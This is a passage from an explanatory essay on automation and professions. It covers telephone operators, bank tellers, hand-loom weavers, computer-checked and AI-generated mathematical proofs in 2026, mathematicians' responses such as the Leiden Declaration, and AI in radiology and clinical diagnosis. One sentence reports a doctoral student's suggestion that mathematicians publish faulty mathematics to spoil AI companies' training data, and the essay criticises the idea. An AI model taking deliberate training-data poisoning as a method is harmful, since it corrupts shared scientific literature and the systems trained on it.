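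Cheaper telephone calls did not create the new jobs, because AT&T usually asked regulators for higher rates when it installed dials, arguing that it had to pay for the equipment. Customers also took over the operators' main task. Operators were still needed for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, but these tasks were more complex, so the companies preferred experienced women. The occupation kept its name but became hard for beginners to enter. The demand for technicians to maintain the new equipment mostly benefited men.

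New York's typesetters later won lifetime job guarantees in exchange for letting their employers automate. The operators had little chance of a similar bargain, because company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s.

### The bank tellers after 2010

People often cite bank tellers as evidence that machines create jobs. Automated teller machines (ATMs) spread through American banks from the 1970s, and in 2011 President Obama mentioned them as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. Bessen then collected figures on tellers, and Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) summarised his finding that their number had held steady or risen slightly as the machines arrived. According to CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000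 in 2010, by which time banks had installed some 400,000 ATMs.

Bessen argued that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. By his figures, the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these figures imply that urban teller jobs fell by about 7% (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), so the growth in teller jobs must have come from outside the cities or from other years. States and Congress were also lifting limits on where banks could open branches, which probably explains part of the increase in branches.

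Bank employment did not grow steadily even before 2010. The Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) noted that it had dropped considerably over the previous decade, although the industry was growing strongly. That decline covers all bank staff, so it doesn't contradict Bessen. But total US employment grew by about 40% between 1980 and 2010, roughly twice as fast as the number of tellers, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even as their number grew.

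The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed. In 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that teller jobs would fall by about 8% by 2026, but Bankrate (2019) reports that they had fallen by slightly more than that a year later. By 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers, some 40% fewer than when teller jobs peaked.

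Online and mobile banking are the most likely main cause. ATMs made branches cheaper to run while customers still wanted to visit them. Phones that can deposit cheques give customers less reason to visit a branch, however cheap it is to run. In terms of the formula, demand for branches had fallen, and an elasticity calculated from the ATM years could not have predicted that.

Bessen published his account in 2015, when the decline in teller jobs was recent and easy to mistake for an effect of the 2008 financial crisis. Later writers had less excuse for ending their accounts in 2010, about the most favorable year for the argument. CCIA stops there, and Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* contrasts travel agents, who had lost over 210,000 jobs, with tellers who "work side by side" with the machines. The decline doesn't refute Bessen's point about ATMs, because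 for about 30 years a machine built to do tellers' work did not reduce their numbers. A person who became a teller in 1980 could have retired before the decline began. Someone who took the job in 2010 because of this history would have made a poor choice, since teller jobs were about to decline.

Accounts of the tellers also tend to leave out pay, though they often say that tellers became more valuable because they now advised customers and sold loans. In the pay data that Autor and Thompson used, tellers earned about $11.70 an hour, averaged over 1980 and 2018 and adjusted for inflation. The average worker already earned about $16 in 1980.

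### Sixty years of slow wages

The largest known gap between the benefits of new technology and workers' pay opened in Britain during the early Industrial Revolution. In a 2009 article, the economic historian Robert Allen compared estimates of output per worker with estimates of real wages (wages adjusted for prices). He called the gap "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s.

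| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Wages eventually caught up, but a child who started work in 1790 would have been near the end of their working life by 1840. Allen argued that factories, cities and machines needed so much investment that most of the early gains went to profits, and that wages rose once there was enough capital for the growing workforce.

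Other historians dispute the size of the gap and its cause. Gregory Clark's wage index shows workers doing considerably better in the early nineteenth century, mainly because he measures prices differently. Britain was also at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, and its population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. Either could have held wages down even without new machines. Still, most estimates show wages rising slowly until at least the 1810s.

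National averages also don't show how unevenly the losses fell. Women and children who spun yarn at home were among the first to lose work, and spinning machines had taken most of it by the early nineteenth century. The same machines at first helped the men and women who wove cloth on hand looms. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, people bought much more of it, and weavers were in short supply. In 1806 a cotton weaver earned about 20 shillings a week, according to estimates the statistician George Wood published in 1910.

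Plain weaving was easy to learn, however, and the good wages attracted newcomers. By 1820 the cotton trade had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers, who earned about 8 shillings. Britain had only some 14,000 power looms then, so most of the fall in wages came before power looms were widespread. Autor and Thompson's model predicts the same result when entry is easy, with many jobs at low pay. Power looms spread quickly after 1820, and by 1830 weavers were earning about 6 shillings. Prices had fallen too, but by far less.

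The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons rejected it in 1808. Many older weavers stayed at their looms because they had few other skills and factories preferred to hire women and children. In 1841 a royal commission on the hand-loom weavers advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. About 40,000 were still weaving cotton by hand in 1850.

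## How have mathematicians received proofs by computer?

Unlike the hand-loom weavers who petitioned Parliament for better pay, the mathematicians who objected to the use of a computer in the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem had no reason to fear for their pay. They argued about whether the result was a proof at all. Now that AI systems find whole proofs, and in 2026 settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, mathematicians argue about their jobs as well.

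### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties. He found that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours, and asked whether this held for every map. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed a proof in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using Kempe's strategy. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. Four colours must then be enough for any map with fewer countries.

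Suppose this smallest map contains a country with exactly three neighbours. Merging that country with one of them gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free for it. The original map therefore needs only four colours, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries "reducible" if an argument like this rules it out.

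The other half of the strategy is to find an "unavoidable set", a list of arrangements at least one of which must appear in every map. If every arrangement on the list is reducible, the smallest five-colour map can't exist. A simple counting argument shows that every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe dealt correctly with countries that have up to four neighbours, but his argument for five was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements, each a cluster of countries with a ring of others around it.

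Appel and Haken worked out the unavoidable set for their proof of the four colour theorem largely by hand. A computer then tested whether each arrangement in the set was reducible, which meant considering every possible colouring of its ring. A ring of 14 countries, the largest they allowed, has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The testing took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

### Could anyone check it?

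Nobody could read 1,200 hours of calculation, so nobody could check the proof in the usual way. A programming mistake might have let a bad arrangement through. Some mathematicians also complained that the proof gave no insight into why four colours are enough. Paul Halmos wrote in 1990 that it relied, in effect, on an oracle.

The fear of mistakes was reasonable, but the serious one that came to light was in the part done by people. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found it in 1981 after checking about 40% of the argument for the unavoidable set, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the whole proof, gave up, and wrote their own by the same method with only 633 arrangements. Robin Wilson's history of the problem, *Four Colours Suffice* (2002), describes a lecture Haken's son gave on the proof, where listeners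 over forty distrusted the computer and those under forty distrusted the hundreds of pages of hand calculation.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem must either change the concept of proof or admit experimental knowledge into mathematics. He described proofs as convincing, formalisable and surveyable, and by surveyable he meant that a competent reader can go through them from beginning to end. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Mathematicians believe it because they trust the machine, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko thought this was much like an imaginary case in which Martians accept a result merely because Simon, a genius among them, says he has verified it.

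Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, the computer changed how proofs are checked but not the concept of proof. That same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary proofs already depend on experience, since anyone who does a long multiplication on paper trusts their own attention and memory.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, supports Detlefsen and Luker. Its proof takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and hardly anyone has read them all. Tymoczko was right that belief in the four colour theorem rests partly on trust in machinery, but a very long human proof also requires trust. In 1976 the only independent check on the computer's part of the four colour proof was to write another program.

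### The Kepler conjecture and its tired referees

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the greengrocer's usual stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998. They reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements of balls and used a computer to show that none was denser than the stack. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

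The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After about four years of work, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they had "run out of energy". The referees were accurately describing how far they had got, not defending an old method against a new one.

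99% certainty would satisfy most scientists, but mathematicians build new results on earlier ones. If a theorem depended on 100 earlier theorems, each independently 99% certain, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof that a computer could check. The *Annals* published a shortened version of his original proof in 2005, and another journal published the full version in 2006. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) listed errors in the original, so the referees had been right to say they were only 99% certain.

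Flyspeck finished in 2014, and Hales and 21 colleagues described it in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015). The main argument reduces the conjecture to three large calculations. An ordinary processor can check that argument in about five hours, but the longest calculation took roughly 5,000 processor-hours. Nobody could survey this proof either, but people no longer had to trust the programs that Hales and Ferguson had written in the 1990s.

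### How a proof checker works

Hales used two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. Most recent work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, with a large shared library of proved results called Mathlib. A proof in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd can take two lines:

```
theorem odd_square (n k : ℤ) (h : n = 2*k + 1) : n*n = 2*(2*k*k + 2*k) + 1 := by
  rw [h]; ring
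```

The first line states the claim that if n is 2k + 1 for whole numbers n and k (so n is odd), then n × n is one more than twice a whole number. In the second line, "rw [h]" replaces n with 2k + 1, and "ring" multiplies out the brackets and confirms that the two sides are equal. If someone typed 3*k in place of the last 2*k, Lean would reject the proof.

Lean commands such as "ring" are programs and may contain mistakes, so Lean makes them produce a complete list of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which makes Lean well suited to proofs by AI.

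This answers most of the worry about mistakes, and much of the worry about surveying, because anyone with a computer can repeat the check. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that someone still has to make sure the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. If the first line above had assumed by mistake that n = n + 1, Lean would have accepted a proof that 1 = 2, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. That mistake is obvious in two lines, but it can be hard to spot in a statement that depends on hundreds of definitions. Halmos's complaint also still applies, since a formal proof usually explains less than a textbook one.

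### What AI proved in 2026

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, but AI showed that it can grow faster. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable followed in July with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and that on 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major open problems.

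On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for new mathematics.

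The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The proof was one of the results behind the title of Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible running between them. The best known fast method guarantees 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a whole class of apparently hard problems turns out to be easy.

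AI then helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than the estimate. The hypothesis implies that the error at that size can't exceed about 550, and it sets a similar limit for every larger number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Only a month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would prove the hypothesis around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

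In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem, so it may miss important questions that few people write about.

Mathematicians do not yet understand all of these proofs. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. At 50 lines a page and 100 pages a day, reading it would take more than nine years. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started on a guide for human readers. On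 1 December hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

Other AI proofs have been easier to learn from. The October release also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, in AI solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

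### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had begun to organise before most of these results appeared. In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they released on 2 June. It sets out five values and five threats to them:

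| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces plausible but wrong arguments, and formal versions can misstate the problem |
| Named people take credit and responsibility for results | Models reuse published work without citing it, sometimes in breach of licences or copyright |
| Anyone can check an argument without private knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding may reward the use of AI for its own sake, which harms people who lack access to it or object to it |
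| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before anyone can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up expert understanding | Companies may steer research towards problems that suit machines, and understanding may be lost |

Eleven recommendations address individual mathematicians. The drafters ask them to disclose the tools they use, make papers easier to review, and share data and software openly. Human authors should keep all the responsibility for correctness and all the credit, and should look for the earlier work behind an AI result. Mathematicians should also explain such results to the public, keep up with the technology and welcome newcomers from other fields. When they choose tools, they should consider the conduct of the companies that make them, and may decide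 to use none. They should weigh the ethical consequences of their research and withdraw from harmful work.

Eight more recommendations are for mathematical societies and research funders:

- build expertise and prepare for major claims that arrive by unusual routes
- take the lead on rules for publishing and reviewing
- hold AI results to strict standards, such as a human description of the central argument or a formal proof
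- protect authors from having their work used as training data without consent
- insist on peer-reviewed publication
- support public laboratories that are independent of industry
- help researchers who work with companies to get legal advice
- take these values into account when funding joint projects with industry

Governments should strengthen authors' legal rights, consult experts before believing company announcements, regulate the AI industry, and pay for public computing. The drafters ask that collaborations with industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another and let employees speak openly about company policy.

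More than 130 people had signed the text by the day of its release, according to Gizmodo. By 11 June it had more than 2,100 signatories, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), by one of the drafters. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text, though its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

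The signatories have little power to enforce any of this. Hospitals can decide which surgeons may remove a gallbladder, but anyone may prove a theorem. In Abbott's terms, mathematicians control posts and journals but have no jurisdiction over proof. Alpöge already departed from two of the recommendations by announcing the Riemann proof on his own website and without a readable account of the argument. The announcement did come with a formal proof, which the drafters also recommend, and outsiders used it to confirm the result within a day.

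### Should mathematicians refuse to help?

Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, responded to the August results the next day in the essay *Mathematicians need to act* (2026). Chu called the Leiden Declaration sensible but too weak, and urged colleagues not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Chu later proposed a moratorium on asking AI for new theorems.

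Chu gives several reasons. People understand mathematics best when they create it, and many will leave the field if they think they add nothing. AI companies have trained their models on the papers of mathematicians whose jobs they now threaten. Each important theorem that a model proves also raises the value of companies whose aims Chu considers dangerous. Chu's proposals include a yearly limit on papers per person, a boycott of the companies, and department committees to set rules on AI. Chu also lists the option of publishing faulty mathematics to spoil the companies' training data, which would damage the literature that Chu wants to protect.

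Other mathematicians have protested. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, compared AI with doping in sport, but also blamed her profession for its prizes and its race to publish. In September more than twenty Fields medallists, including Tao and Peter Scholze, warned companies not to treat open problems merely as benchmarks. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed their statement within days. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

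Aaronson asked readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying that to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian who sent him pages of astonishing formulas. He still wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better and to keep human understanding central. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that the profession should stop treating theorems as property and reward judgement, explanation and teaching. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, and they would respect colleagues who refuse to use AI. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, welcomed the Riemann proof as a good sign and expects mathematics to become more like an experimental science, in which people work out why a machine's answer is true.

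The strongest reply to Chu is that a ban would slow the growth of the understanding it was meant to protect. Chu concedes this, and also that a ban is unlikely to succeed, but thinks the ethical case stands. The weakest part of the case is the claim that the companies' success depends on mathematicians' collaboration. Models now solve many problems with little outside help, and Lean does much of the checking, so a boycott could embarrass the companies but probably could not stop them.

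### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Many of the people who have publicly discussed the future of mathematics, including Etingof and Gerovitch, are established academics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. They planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. They received 268 anonymous responses and published the results as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* on 29 October 2026. Almost everyone responded before 6 October, so the results barely reflect OpenAI's large release and do not reflect the Riemann proof at all.

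| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

These figures come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to. Among those who described how they used AI, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove particular results, while 13% had generated complete proofs. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription,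 often because they feared falling behind.

Taking part was voluntary, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. If people whose hopes had fallen were three times as likely to respond as others, the 70% would correspond to about 44% of everyone who saw the questionnaire, which is still a large share. The career question also measured only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counted the same as someone who had given up.

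In their comments, respondents described a loss of trust. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, and they agreed to solve it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof. Some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work, and others said their supervisors had told them to ask AI instead.

More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the profession than do nothing but digest and explain AI proofs, which is close to the future that some senior mathematicians recommend. Some doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young people to do this, and others objected to the work itself. The respondents' most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or enjoying beauty, followed by solving problems.

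### Doubts about the tool, the purpose and the jobs

Formal proof has largely settled two doubts about the tool: the fear of bugs in Appel and Haken's program and the Kepler referees' remaining 1% uncertainty. Doubts about what AI could do have held up less well. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, on Schneier on Security, described AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The Riemann proof followed three months later. The remaining doubt about the tool is whether each formal statement matches the intended theorem, which specialists can check case by case.

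Halmos's complaint was about the purpose of mathematics, and he did not dispute that four colours are enough. Scholze made a similar point in supporting the Leiden Declaration, saying that the goal of research is "human understanding of mathematics" (quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). A more reliable proof checker can't answer this objection. How much it matters depends on what someone wants from a theorem. A programmer whose method works only if the Riemann hypothesis is true can now rely on it, but a number theorist who wants to know why it is true still has to make sense of 17 million lines.

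Mathematicians hardly discussed jobs in 1976, because the computer did checking that no mathematician was paid to do, and Appel and Haken got the credit. In 2026 AI does the work that universities judge when they hire mathematicians. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that until the end of August, being first to prove a theorem had been the main standard for appointments and promotion. One survey respondent compared the $40,000 a year that a postdoctoral researcher costs with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. Worries about jobs, unlike doubts about errors, grow as the tool improves. Nobody has yet published figures showing that departments have cut posts because of AI, so the evidence so far consists of expectations.

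In October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops, professional standards and checking AI results. One commenter on Tao's blog calculated that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year research posts.

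## What are doctors and lawyers disputing about AI now?

Every American state requires a license to practice medicine or law, but not mathematics, so doctors and lawyers can ask courts and licensing boards to keep a tool out of their work. Their professional bodies have mostly encouraged members to use AI with care. The disputes are sharpest where AI would advise patients or clients without a professional involved.

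### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In 2025 he said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI.

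The number of American radiologists has grown since his speech. The economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, puts the growth at about 10% in ten years. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives a total of 38,306 in 2022, about 12% more than in 2010, but the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. These counts cover different years and probably include different people. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026.

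Demand explains much of this. The population is ageing, more people have health insurance, and the number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists. The share of radiologists who leave the field each year also rose, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Payment rules matter too, because Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and many AI tools have saved them little time. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), said that detection software can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which of its findings are false.

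Hinton's career advice was therefore wrong. A doctor who ignored it and began the usual five years of training in 2017 would have qualified during a shortage. His forecast about the tool was more accurate, at least for mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammogram reader on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%. Both figures look low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The software was slightly worse at clearing healthy women, with about 90 more false alarms for every 10,000 of them. Twelve sites then tried it on current patients, without letting it affect their care, and the researchers had to adjust its settings because the new images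 differed from the old ones.

### The Swedish mammogram trial

The strongest evidence on AI in radiology comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software marked suspicious spots and gave each woman's images a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. That is about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so roughly 88 women would have had one reader and 12 would have had two.

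The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared how many women in each group developed an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

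| MASAI, about 53,000 women in each group | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that goal. Because the range includes no difference, the trial doesn't show that AI prevented any interval cancers.

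The table also implies that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group, where the 82 interval cancers were 19.5% of the total, against about 262 in the other group. That is 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would not have shown up within two years. Some of them were probably dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, and others might never have harmed anyone. Only longer follow-up can show how many were of each kind, and the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, not deaths.

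Radiologists have not fought the AI tested in MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammogram screening. Kristina Lång, the radiologist who led the trial, expects more Swedish regions to join those already using it. Radiologists are in short supply, so the AI threatens few jobs for now, even though it cut their reading workload by 44%. The first American mammogram software, by contrast, left radiologists with as many images to read and more marks to check. MASAI did not test whether software can read mammograms without a radiologist.

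### Who will become a radiologist?

American hospitals offered 1,478 training posts in radiology in 2026, 5% more than in 2025 and the most ever, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). But RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) reports that 1,741 graduates applied for first-year posts in diagnostic radiology, 14% fewer than in 2023. Francis Deng, a radiologist in Baltimore, attributes part of the fall to uncertainty about AI, though he notes that interest in the specialty has always gone up and down. Nearly all the posts were still filled. If that uncertainty does explain some of the fall, Hinton's prediction may be making the shortage a little worse.

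Trainees also have to learn to catch the software's mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, provides some evidence for this worry. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI for some patients. Before the AI arrived, doctors there found growths that can turn cancerous in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomised, and a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

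Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, raises a related concern that AI may absorb the routine tasks beginners do. Jones also describes a shortage of radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, some 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size. Jones runs training schemes for a large hospital employer there and so has a stake in the argument, but the vacancies are real.

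### Diagnosis on paper and in the clinic

In October 2026 *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft in which a single AI model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses up to three tests at a time, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks the work. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that the system solved about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors who were allowed to look things up solved about 36%.

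In one case, a patient had suffered for months from falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The ordinary GPT-5 model focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an old stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) makes clear that the doctors in the comparison were generalists, who in practice would ask a specialist about a puzzling patient. Journals also choose cases that are hard and were eventually solved, whereas most patients have something common or something that goes away undiagnosed. Still, these objections don't fully explain a gap of 47 points, and the system is clearly very good at hard diagnoses. Microsoft plans to try it with real patients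 at an American medical centre. Treatment may be harder, since it depends on what the patient wants and can tolerate, and The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) still rated doctors higher at weighing treatment options.

A good diagnosis doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave its staff an AI assistant that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. OpenAI, which supplied the model, reported in 2025 that over 39,849 visits, staff with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 of the clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own,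 to work with or without the assistant, and checked on 9,347 patients two weeks later.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the assistant lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but this result could easily be due to chance. Officers with the assistant wrote better notes and more suitable treatment plans. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, which most people recover from even when the treatment isn't ideal, so a trial would need many more patients to detect a small benefit.

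Officers also often did not fully follow the assistant's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232, and the experts considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and that one officer referred an infant with a heart defect she believes she would have missed without the assistant.

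Some doctors rely on AI too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians judged skin conditions with help from a model that gave wrong answers or citations on some questions. They weren't told about these errors. Their accuracy rose overall, but they also followed the model into mistakes. Suppose a doctor alone would get 70 cases in 100 right, and the model gets 86 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, a doctor who always copies the model will correct about 26 mistakes but get about 10 cases wrong that the doctor alone would have got right. Patients do better on average, but those 10 could fairly complain about the doctor's reliance on the model.

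### Prescriptions and therapy

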